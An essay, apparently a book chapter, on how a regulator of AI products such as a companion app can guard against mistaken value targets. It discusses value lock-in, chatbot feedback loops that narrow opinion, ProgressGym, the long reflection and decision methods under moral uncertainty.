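Scheduled reviews can be slow to correct mistakes, even when nobody cancels them. Suppose a regulator has adopted a mistaken indicator, reviews it every five years, and has a 10 per cent chance of fixing it each time. The probability that the error remains after four reviews, or 20 years, is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. The regulator is more likely than not to have fixed it only by the seventh review, after 35 years. If better evidence raised the chance of a fix to 30 per cent per review, the probability that the error remains after 20 years would fall to 24 per cent.

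This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that an error missed at one review is just as likely to be corrected at the next. Suppose half of all errors are noticeable, with a 20 per cent chance of correction at each review, and the other half are shared by everyone, so no reviewer looks for them. The average chance of correction at the first review is still 10 per cent. But after a century of five-yearly reviews, the original calculation leaves 12 per cent of errors in place, while the revised one leaves 51 per cent, nearly all of them shared. The American norm against interracial marriage in 1958 was an error that most review panels of the time would have shared.

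### When the regulated do the revising

Reviewing the target more often would fix errors sooner, but it would also give companies more chances to weaken a good target. A company that would save £10 million from a lower threshold can afford to answer every consultation, while most of the million users who would each lose a little will never hear about the consultations. In 2006 the researchers Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reported that businesses had submitted more than half the comments on 40 US rules, and that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction those businesses wanted.

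The earlier calculation can include this danger. Suppose each review has a 10 per cent chance of repairing a bad target and a 5 per cent chance of spoiling a good one. In the long run, the target will be good two thirds of the time, because 10 per cent of one third equals 5 per cent of two thirds, so repairs balance damage. Annual reviews with the same odds would reach that level sooner than five-yearly ones, but would not raise it. To do better, the regulator has to change the odds by making good revisions easier or bad ones harder.

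A regulator could pay for representatives of users, so that companies are not the only ones taking part when a target is revised. It could also require anyone who proposes a change to publish the data behind it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes recent US rule changes that took effect before courts could review them. Even if a court later finds such a change unlawful, a company whose deadline the agency extended has already benefited. A regulator could therefore delay any loosening of a target until the period for legal challenge has passed, with an exception for emergencies.

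A rule that makes a target slower to loosen than to tighten prolongs the harm when the target is too strict. If a mistaken threshold keeps a helpful companion from isolated people, they go without it for longer. The rule makes sense where the harm from a weak target is worse or harder to undo than the harm from a strict one, as it was with the ozone layer.

### The argument for value lock-in

In these cases a later majority or president could still change the rule. Some philosophers worry about a future in which nobody could. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues for taking this danger seriously, roughly as follows.

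1. Moral progress is not automatic. MacAskill thinks the abolition of slavery depended heavily on particular campaigners, and that without them slavery might have lasted much longer.
2. People who gain power often try to make their values permanent, and some come close. Several schools of thought competed in ancient China until the Han dynasty favoured Confucianism, which then shaped Chinese government for most of two thousand years.
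3. Such arrangements have ended because rulers died, their successors disagreed or rivals defeated them. Software does not age, and its owners can copy it exactly, so a regime run by advanced AI might escape these limits.
4. The values that guide the first dominant AI systems could therefore last indefinitely.
5. Every past generation held some values that now look terrible, and the present one probably does too. It would be better to keep many moral views alive than to fix any of them.

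Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine the third and fourth steps more closely in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They think that with artificial general intelligence, an institution could preserve its values for millions of years if it wanted to.

The institution would begin by storing the values in digital form. Because a written constitution is ambiguous, it could also store a mind, either an AI system or a detailed simulation of a human brain, and consult it about new cases. Next, it would protect the record by keeping several copies and correcting any that differed from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. The institution would then need AI workers that actually pursue the stored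 values. To keep them from drifting, it could restart them from the original copy and have them check one another. Finally, it would have to be too strong for any rival to overthrow and spread out enough to survive any natural disaster.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution would be feasible, not that anyone will build one. They assume that its builders can make AI systems pursue the goals they choose.

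### Doubts about permanence

Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. His Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the argument and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* later supplied much of the missing detail, mostly about technology rather than politics.

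The political step is the most doubtful. A permanent institution has to defeat or absorb every competitor, including groups that gain an advantage by dropping some of its values. The economist Robin Hanson has also argued that large software systems and organisations tend to become so rigid with age that they cannot cope with new conditions. A regime that refused to change its values might become less able to adapt in other ways too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer that the institution could regularly rebuild its software and check each new version against the stored values. That seems possible in principle, but nobody has run any organisation this way for even a decade.

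Interpretation is another difficulty. A mind stored in 2030 and consulted in 2330 would have to apply its values to things it had never imagined, and two faithful copies with different briefings might disagree. The institution could always follow the same copy with the same briefing, but this would perfectly preserve that mind's reactions and might not preserve the founders' values.

These objections are stronger against a lock-in lasting millions of years than against one lasting a century. A government could move much closer to a century-long lock-in by building its target into the AI systems that run public services and then using the same systems to review the target.

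### Systems that shape the values they learn

Values could also become entrenched without anyone planning it. Developers train chatbots on what people write and on which replies people prefer, and the chatbots then influence what their users think. If a regulator checks a chatbot's values against a public survey, and most of the public uses that chatbot, the values may match partly because the chatbot has changed people's opinions. The developer then trains the next version on those changed opinions.

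*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In its model, each member of a group estimates an unknown number from their own noisy measurements, and an AI adviser combines everyone's opinions and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The adviser then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

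The outcome depends on the number of people, how much the adviser trusts each person's opinion, and how much each person trusts the adviser's. The product of these three numbers is the factor by which old opinions gain or lose weight on each trip round the loop. If the factor is below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements lead the group to the truth. This happens with 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.05, which gives a factor of 0.25. If both levels are 0.2 instead, the factor is 4. Old opinions then gain weight faster than the new evidence, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer and become ever more sure of it.

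Even millions of users may not be enough to cross that threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people. It also assumes there is a true number to find, though not everyone believes moral questions have true answers.

A simulation tested the same loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people with opinions on one of four controversies, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. However, the 100 characters were a poor sample of humanity because they shared one underlying model, which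 may have its own biases. They also received no new facts during the experiment.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in real conversations. They used a year of records from a site that gave people access to OpenAI's models, covering about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users. They extracted 5.4 million ideas, arranged them in a tree of related topics, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas usually were. They were most interested in the 2.5 per cent of ideas about morality, politics or religion.

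Among people using GPT-4, the diversity of these ideas fell over the year, but among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose. The clearer evidence is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A further test, which followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between them, estimated a decline on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

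Users' messages can become less diverse without their values becoming locked in. Users might stop raising abortion with a chatbot because the new version gives dull answers about it, but still disagree about abortion as much as before. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. They suggest a stronger test in which a browser extension alters chatbots' replies for a random selection of users. The model's lesson for regulators is to protect sources of evidence outside the loop, for instance by regularly surveying people who do not use the product and keeping records of what users thought before they started using it.

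### Training AI on moral change

Tianyi Qiu, who led that work, had earlier helped propose a more ambitious remedy. If AI systems entrench present values because developers train them on present opinions, developers could also train them on how opinions change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test this idea, using 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They trained two language models on each century's writing to stand in for the people of that time, and used 5,104 questions to describe each model's values along 19 dimensions.

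An AI system then moves through the centuries and faces three tests. One requires it to keep up with values as they change, and another requires it to anticipate the values of later centuries. The hardest test includes the feedback loop, in which the system's answers also influence the simulated people. The system scores well on this test if their values end up close to those of later generations.

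Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only learned each century's values with systems that projected past changes forward. No method did best on every test, but projecting a straight line always did worse than at least one alternative, either following current values or fitting a curve. American support for same-sex marriage shows how a straight line can mislead. A line through the 1996 and 2022 figures predicts 78 per cent for 2026, but Gallup measured 65.

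Qiu and colleagues stress that their results are exploratory. Nearly all the text is in English, and the historical models reflected the values of their own centuries only to a limited extent. A deeper problem is that a system scores well on "progress" by approaching the values that people later came to hold. Although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, this scoring measures progress only if later values are generally better. A society that slid into tyranny would also produce a trend, and a system could score well by reaching that society's later values early.

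### The long reflection

If nobody can yet say which changes are improvements, humanity could postpone its irreversible choices until it knows more. The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped devise the reversal test, proposed this in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level. Then, during a "long reflection" lasting perhaps for centuries, people would compare visions of the future before committing to any. Ordinary life and politics would continue, and only irreversible choices would have to wait. A few centuries of delay would matter little if the future might last for millions of years.

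Hanson called the long reflection a bad idea in 2021. Postponing every irreversible step, such as settling another star system, would require a government able to stop anyone from taking one alone. After several centuries, that government might be unwilling to give up its power, and people who had grown up under it might not want it to. The long reflection would then have produced the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. Centuries of discussion also might not end in agreement, and any agreement might come from social pressure rather than good arguments.

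MacAskill accepts part of this. He thinks a full long reflection is unlikely and would settle for a world with free speech, many different societies and free movement between them, so that better ideas have a chance to spread. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people would have to entrench some institutions, such as protections for debate, to keep everything else open.

A regulator could adopt a small part of the proposal by requiring more evidence for decisions that a successor would find harder to reverse. Approving a companion app for three years would need only ordinary evidence. Approving the release of a model that anyone can download would need much more, since no later regulator could recall every copy. But caution about irreversible steps also delays good ones. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980, was meant to be permanent,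 and few people would have wanted to delay it for a century of debate.

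## How sure a regulator can be about the good

How long a regulator should hesitate before an irreversible step depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong. It may be wrong about facts, such as how many users a companion app will make lonelier, which a better trial can help establish. It may also be wrong about whether loneliness matters when the lonely person is content. This second kind of doubt is called moral uncertainty, and no trial can settle it alone. Many debates in ethics set aside even factual doubt by focusing on imaginary cases in which everyone knows exactly what each choice will bring about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

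Officials who set a target for human benefit will usually be sincere, and most of the public may agree with them, but neither fact is strong evidence that they are right. Agreement is better evidence when people form their views independently, and people mostly learn their moral views from their parents and from the same schools and newspapers as their neighbours. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

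### Mill on assuming infallibility

John Stuart Mill observed that nearly everyone admits to being fallible but few people take precautions against it. Those who distrust their own judgement trust "the world" instead, by which they mean their own party, church or class. Yet every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. Mill concluded that anyone who silences an opinion because they are sure it is false treats their own certainty as absolute certainty. Honest people can make this mistake too, and Mill thought the court that condemned Socrates to death for impiety and immorality sincerely believed him guilty.

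Mill then considered an objection that a regulator might raise. Governments have to act on their best judgement, and the objection is that they should also do so when they suppress a doctrine they think dangerous. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Mill replied that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from presuming it true in order to prevent such attempts. In his view, people may act on a belief as long as others remain free to challenge it. The beliefs we have most reason to trust, he wrote, rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

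A regulator can make its happiness target harder to refute even if it censors nobody and so seems to pass Mill's test. Suppose it requires companies to report life satisfaction and nothing else. After ten years it will have millions of ratings but no record of how often users saw their friends, so a critic who thinks friendship matters in itself will have no data to cite. To keep the target open to refutation, as Mill required, the regulator would have to spend some of its budget measuring things that are unimportant under its own theory.

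Mill also argued that the usefulness of a belief is a matter of opinion, and needs as much discussion as the belief does. He was answering people who defend a belief as too useful to question, as Devlin later defended a common morality.

### Berlin against a final harmony

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that nobody has grounds to expect open discussion to end in a single complete account of the good. In ordinary experience, good things conflict. Complete liberty allows the strong to prey on the weak, and justice sometimes rules out mercy. A patient who learns that her disease is incurable gains knowledge but loses happiness. Such conflicts could disappear in a perfect world only if all true values were compatible, and Berlin knew of no reason to believe that they are. If they aren't, choosing between them involves a real loss, and no official could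 make the choice by calculation.

Berlin also thought the belief in a final harmony was dangerous. In a 1994 address for the University of Toronto, he blamed it for the worst crimes of the twentieth century (Berlin, 2014). He argued that people who are sure a perfect society is within reach will accept any sacrifice to achieve it. They will regard anyone who resists as stupid or wicked, and will move from persuasion to laws and then to violence. Berlin granted that fear, greed and tribal hatred had also played a part, and said he was not a historian.

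His argument is stronger against certainty than against the idea of a single good. Layard and De Neve think happiness is the only ultimate good, but they also want officials to check whether adding it up differently would change a decision. A government that recognized nine goods could still be certain of its list and enforce it brutally.

Berlin's own alternative, his account of plural values, also contains what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "many ambiguities and even obscurities", and one of them matters to a regulator. Berlin denied that all values fit on one scale, but he recommended trading a certain amount of liberty for a certain amount of equality, which sounds like using a scale. He could answer that people make each trade for a particular case and need not apply its terms to the next, but then companies could not predict what a regulator would approve.

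### Whether present societies are making a grave mistake

Mill and Berlin give reasons for thinking that any society might be wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that ours probably is. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, closer to death or slavery than to insult, that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility.

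His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society practised slavery, religious persecution, judicial torture or something comparable, and many of the people involved believed they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people. Present societies are in much the same position, because they can see the moral progress they have made but not how much remains.

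Past moral catastrophes are weaker evidence of a present one than they first appear. If a historian found a catastrophe in each of 20 past societies, the rule that Critch and Krueger applied to extinction would put the chance of finding one in the next society at (20 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 95 per cent. But societies copy their neighbours, so the 20 may not be independent cases. If they amount to only three, the same rule gives 80 per cent. The rule also assumes that the next society resembles the earlier ones, but modern democracies have near-universal schooling, a free press and votes for many of the groups that earlier societies oppressed. Williams concedes that the induction must fail for some generation if moral progress is ever completed. He doubts that it fails for his own, because the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.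 His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

More seriously, the argument relies on present values to condemn the past. If those values are as unreliable as Williams suspects, its verdicts on the past may be too. He can reply that the induction needs only a few secure judgements, such as that slavery was wrong. Someone can be sure of that and still be unsure about the morality of prisons or of how we treat pigs.

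Williams's second argument relies on probability rather than history. Suppose a person is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as the scale of imprisonment or the neglect of world poverty, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 questions are independent, the chance that none of the practices is catastrophically wrong is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent, so at least one probably is. If all 15 instead depended on one shared assumption, that chance would be 95 per cent, and if no two of the mistakes could occur together, it would be only 25 per cent. Williams thinks many of them do exclude each other, since a state cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Others surely go together, because anyone who is wrong about how to treat pigs is probably wrong about cows. The 46 per cent figure is therefore an illustration, but many small chances of error can still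 add up to a large one.

The treatment of animals is a familiar candidate for a wrong that goes unnoticed, and the treatment of AI systems may be another. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some present AI systems have wellbeing, though it admits that the uncertainty may never go away. It concludes that lowering an AI's wellbeing without a compensating benefit would be wrong. If so, the trial of the companion app should also have considered the wellbeing of the AI.

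A regulator cannot insure against every such mistake, because guarding against one often risks the opposite one. Williams therefore recommends general precautions: faster progress in ethics and science, money in reserve, and laws that are easy to change. He would also consider sacrifices on the scale of a war, including less privacy and a medical system that puts keeping people productive ahead of relieving the suffering of the old and dying. He admits that such measures might be mistakes too. The modest precautions are worth having, but the drastic ones would impose large and certain harm on dying patients to guard against a wrong that nobody has identified.

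### What philosophers believe

If moral questions have experts, philosophers are the obvious candidates. In October and November 2020, the PhilPapers Survey asked 7,685 of them about their views, and 1,785 completed it.

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What does well-being consist of? | An objective list, 53% | Desire satisfaction, 19%; hedonism, 13% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes (moral realism), 62% | No (anti-realism), 26% |
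| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Duties and rules, 32%; consequences, 31% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No, 77% | Yes, 13% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, but animal products are fine, 27%; neither, 18% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |

(Philosophers could give other answers, and on some questions could accept more than one, so the rows do not add up to 100. Fewer than a thousand answered the question about well-being.)

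The sample leans heavily towards one tradition. Nearly half of the participants were American, and 80 per cent said they worked in analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking universities. A survey of Confucian scholars might give very different results.

Disagreement of this kind does not prove that there is no right answer, since geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, a question that had one. The 53 per cent majority for the objective-list theory does not prove that the theory is true either. Philosophers train one another and read the same books, and the survey's organisers think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

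The disagreement makes great confidence hard to justify. A regulator that was 95 per cent sure of hedonism would have to explain why only about one in eight of those who answered the question accept it. Most philosophers may be attached to knowledge and achievement because they have built their careers on them, but the regulator would need to check whether something similar had shaped its own view. For example, it might favour hedonism because happiness has the most convenient data.

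Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about theory. Three quarters of those surveyed reject capital punishment, but no theory of ethics attracts even two fifths. A regulator may therefore be surer of judgements about particular products than of any general account of the good.

Opinions also change slowly. Among philosophers who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, most shifts in the balance of opinion were under two percentage points.

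*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* distinguishes a public authority's own doubt about morality from the fact that intelligent people reasoning in good faith will reach different moral conclusions. A public authority faces both problems together, and even an official with no moral doubts would still owe reasons to citizens who disagree.

### What it means to be wrong

Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the 96 per cent of Americans who did not approve of interracial marriage in 1958 failed to recognise a moral truth, much as doctors who bled their patients failed to recognise what was making those patients ill.

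Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, but they can explain the mistake in several ways. Some say that a moral rule is sound if people would accept it under fair conditions, and that nobody who didn't know their own race would have accepted this one. (Philosophers disagree about whether to call this view anti-realist.) Others hold that a moral statement expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. They can still say that an attitude is defective if it depends on ignorance, or if the person would drop it after getting to know the people concerned. A relativist can say that the rule contradicted America's own ideals of liberty and equality, but has trouble criticising a society whose cruel values are consistent with each other.

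The most radical anti-realists think that all moral claims are false, so they would say no target can be morally mistaken. Even they can say that a target fails to give people what they want. Under almost every view, then, a regulator could come to regret its target for good reasons, so it does not have to settle the dispute over moral realism before it prepares for error.

### Three ways to decide without being sure

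Philosophers have developed several methods for acting under moral uncertainty. Most begin with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve the companion app and has divided its confidence among three conceptions of benefit. The app gets a score under each conception, and rejecting it scores zero under all three.

| Conception | Credence | Score for the app | Credence × score |
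|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.45 | +10 | +4.5 |
| Flourishing | 0.35 | −6 | −2.1 |
| Current morality | 0.20 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +1.6 |

The simplest method is to follow one's favourite theory. The regulator has the most credence in happiness, so it approves the app. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain that this method is unsatisfactory because its result depends on how one counts theories. If the regulator notices that its happiness view combines two views, one about life satisfaction (0.25) and one about momentary feeling (0.20), then flourishing becomes the favourite and the regulator rejects the app, even though it is no less confident than before that the app is good.

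A similar method avoids the problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. Two conceptions with a combined credence of 0.55 count against the app, so it loses by 55 to 45 however anyone divides them. But this method ignores how much is at stake, so the app would still lose if it scored +1,000 on the happiness view and −0.01 on the other two.

The method with the most support, maximising expected choiceworthiness, takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. The regulator averages each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by its credence in each theory, and chooses the option with the highest average. The app averages +1.6, so the regulator approves it. MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the method against the two simpler rules in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend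 it at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*. Much of its appeal comes from treating doubt about values the way most decision theorists already treat doubt about facts.

That analogy can fail if the credences themselves shift. A regulator might trust the happiness view more when it assesses a game and the flourishing view more when it assesses a school tutor. *Accounting for Context* (2026) finds that the method may then violate a very weak requirement, that one should not choose an option when some other option ranks higher under every theory. For example, suppose one product scores 10 under the first theory and 2 under the second, while another product scores 9 and 1. If the regulator puts 90 per cent of its confidence in the second theory when it looks at the first product, and 90 per cent in the first theory when it looks at the second, the averages are 2.8 and 8.2. The method then selects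 the second product, even though it scores lower under both theories. The regulator can prevent this by fixing its credences before it compares options.

### The exchange rate between theories

The +1.6 depends on the assumption that a point on the happiness scale is worth the same as a point on the flourishing scale. Suppose the regulator decides it has been overstating happiness and halves that scale, so the app scores +5 on it. The total becomes 2.25 − 2.1 − 0.8 = −0.65, and the app fails, even though there is no new evidence about the app or its users and the regulator hasn't changed its mind about which theory is most likely.

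*Making Decisions Under Moral Uncertainty* says the theories' units lack an "exchange rate". Currencies have exchange rates because people trade them, but no one trades happiness points for flourishing points. Neither theory contains a rate either, because each was built as a complete account of what matters. A hedonist asked how many points of friendship equal one point of pleasure will answer that friendship without pleasure is worth nothing.

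One response is to put every theory on the same scale, for example by scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. With only two options, approving the app then scores 1 on happiness and 0 on the other two theories, for a weighted average of 0.45, while rejecting it averages 0.55. This matches the 55 to 45 vote, because equalising the scales removes the information about stakes that made the method attractive.

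The regulator can recover some of it by setting each view's scale across all the products it expects to review. If most products are about equally good on the happiness view but the app is much better, the app will score high on that view's scale. But the result then depends on which other products are on the list, and a company might improve its chances by submitting a few terrible ones.

### A parliament of theories

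Newberry and Ord propose replacing the average with a negotiation in an imagined parliament, where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain, suggest new options and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but until the vote the delegates all believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

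Belief in a lottery gives everyone a reason to compromise. Suppose someone proposes a limited version of the app that switches off at nine each evening and never discourages users from going out.

| Conception | Delegates | Full app | No app | Average result of the lottery | Limited app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 45 | +10 | 0 | +4.5 | +5 |
| Flourishing | 35 | −6 | 0 | −2.7 | −2 |
| Current morality | 20 | −4 | 0 | −1.8 | −1 |

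Without a deal, the full app has a 45 per cent chance of winning. All three groups do better with the limited version than they would on average in that lottery, so they should agree on it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead mean choosing the full app, because the limited one averages only +1.35. Newberry and Ord think the averaging method tends to pick extremes, while a parliament is better at finding an option everyone can accept. A parliament also needs no exchange rate, since each group compares options only on its own scale.

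But the flourishing and current-morality delegates together have 55 votes. If they knew that the majority would win, they could reject the app outright, which they both prefer to the limited version. They compromise only because they are deceived about the rules. Newberry and Ord accept that real delegates would soon notice, but say that imaginary ones can stay ignorant. That works for one person thinking through a decision. A regulator that appointed a board with real advocates for each theory would actually have to draw lots, and it is hard to imagine a minister explaining to a company that its product was rejected that way.

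The parliament also has the defects of voting. Its votes can form a cycle, as the citizens' panel's did when each of its three aggregation rules lost to another. And if it considers one product at a time, delegates cannot trade concessions on a product they hardly care about for support on one they care about a lot. Considering every future product at once would solve this, but no regulator could do it.

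### Fanaticism

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also let an option with a tiny probability of enormous value dominate everything else. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) traces this problem to the ordinary theory of expected value. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who gave that theory very little credence might still have to organise their life around it.

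Suppose the regulator gives a credence of one in a thousand to the view that simulated affection is a desecration, and that the app scores −10,000 on this view. The view contributes −10 to the total, which falls from +1.6 to about −8.4. Then somebody points out an equally improbable view, on which every conversation creates a blissful digital mind and the app scores +20,000. The total rises to about +11.6. The three conceptions that the regulator takes seriously no longer affect the decision, and a company's lawyers could win by inventing a theory with large enough numbers. The revolutionaries Berlin described reasoned in a similar way about an infinitely valuable future, except that they were certain of it.

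The regulator could cap every theory's scores, for example at 100 points either way. The desecration view would then contribute only −0.1, but a disaster and one a thousand times worse would get the same score once both were over the limit. In the parliament, a theory with a credence of one in a thousand gets one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes it assigns. This also has a drawback. Newberry and Ord cite a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty either gives too much weight to tiny chances of huge gains, gives them too little, or ranks options in a circle.

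Some timidity seems the best of the three options for a public body. A timid regulator can still take into account unlikely disasters such as human extinction, which nearly every moral view counts as terrible.

### The case for deciding anyway

A regulator can use doubt about the good as an excuse to wait, but waiting is also a decision, because the app meanwhile stays on the market or stays off it. If it stays on, the company chooses the measure of success, and will probably choose minutes of use. If it stays off, 900 people in every thousand miss a small improvement in their lives. Companies can also benefit from prolonging doubt. In 1969, when the evidence about cigarettes was already strong, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." Industry once commissioned scientists to raise doubts about evidence, and could as easily commission philosophers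 to raise doubts about what is good.

Some wrongs are also certain enough to act on. Berlin, who distrusted final answers, thought no court or parliament could make it right to torture people, punish them without trial, or order children to denounce their parents. "Principles are not less sacred because their duration cannot be guaranteed," he wrote. He identified these limits by their long and wide acceptance. That test is not safe by itself, since bans on homosexual acts were once widely accepted for a long time too.

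A better test for a regulator is whether the credible views agree. An AI companion that encourages suicidal users to kill themselves scores below zero on happiness, flourishing and current morality. Its average score is negative whatever credence each view gets and whatever exchange rate is used between their scales, and every delegate in the moral parliament votes against it. These difficult methods matter only for products on which the views disagree.

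### What a regulator could publish

For those products, the regulator can at least show how it reached its decision by publishing its assumptions, including the credences, the scores and the exchange rate, and saying how far each could move before the decision changed. In the worked case, it would still approve the app if a happiness point were worth only 64 per cent of what it assumed. It would also approve the app with any credence in happiness above about 35 per cent, provided the other two credences stayed in the same ratio to each other. A reader whose credence in happiness is 20 per cent can therefore see that they should oppose the app, and why.

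No instrument measures a credence, so an official who wants to approve the app can choose 0.45 because that figure supports approval. Publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a single figure. If the plausible range runs from 0.25 to 0.60, the regulator should say that its theory does not settle the matter and that it is making a judgement.

The regulator could then publish the best case against its decision, written by someone who believes it. Mill admired the Catholic Church for hearing a devil's advocate before it declared anyone a saint. Courts publish dissenting opinions, and later judges sometimes adopt them. For the companion app, an advocate of flourishing might write that the trial ended before most users had time to lose a friend. The regulator should not choose the dissenter itself, because it would be tempted to choose a weak one.

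Finally, the regulator could state in advance which findings would change its mind. Some would concern facts. If the gain in happiness were less than 64 per cent of the estimate, the total would turn negative. A wrong exchange rate could have the same effect, but a longer trial can detect an error in the happiness estimate. Approval would also fail if evidence of lost friendships pushed the flourishing score below about −10.6.

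Other findings would also be relevant to the credences. Suppose that people who gave up the app after two years said they had been wasting their lives, although they had rated those lives at 8 while using it. A hedonist could attribute this to poor memory, or to a new attitude that changed how they saw the past. A regulator that had assigned a credence of 0.45 to happiness ought to say before the interviews begin whether such answers would lower that figure, because afterwards it will be easy to find a reason not to lower it.
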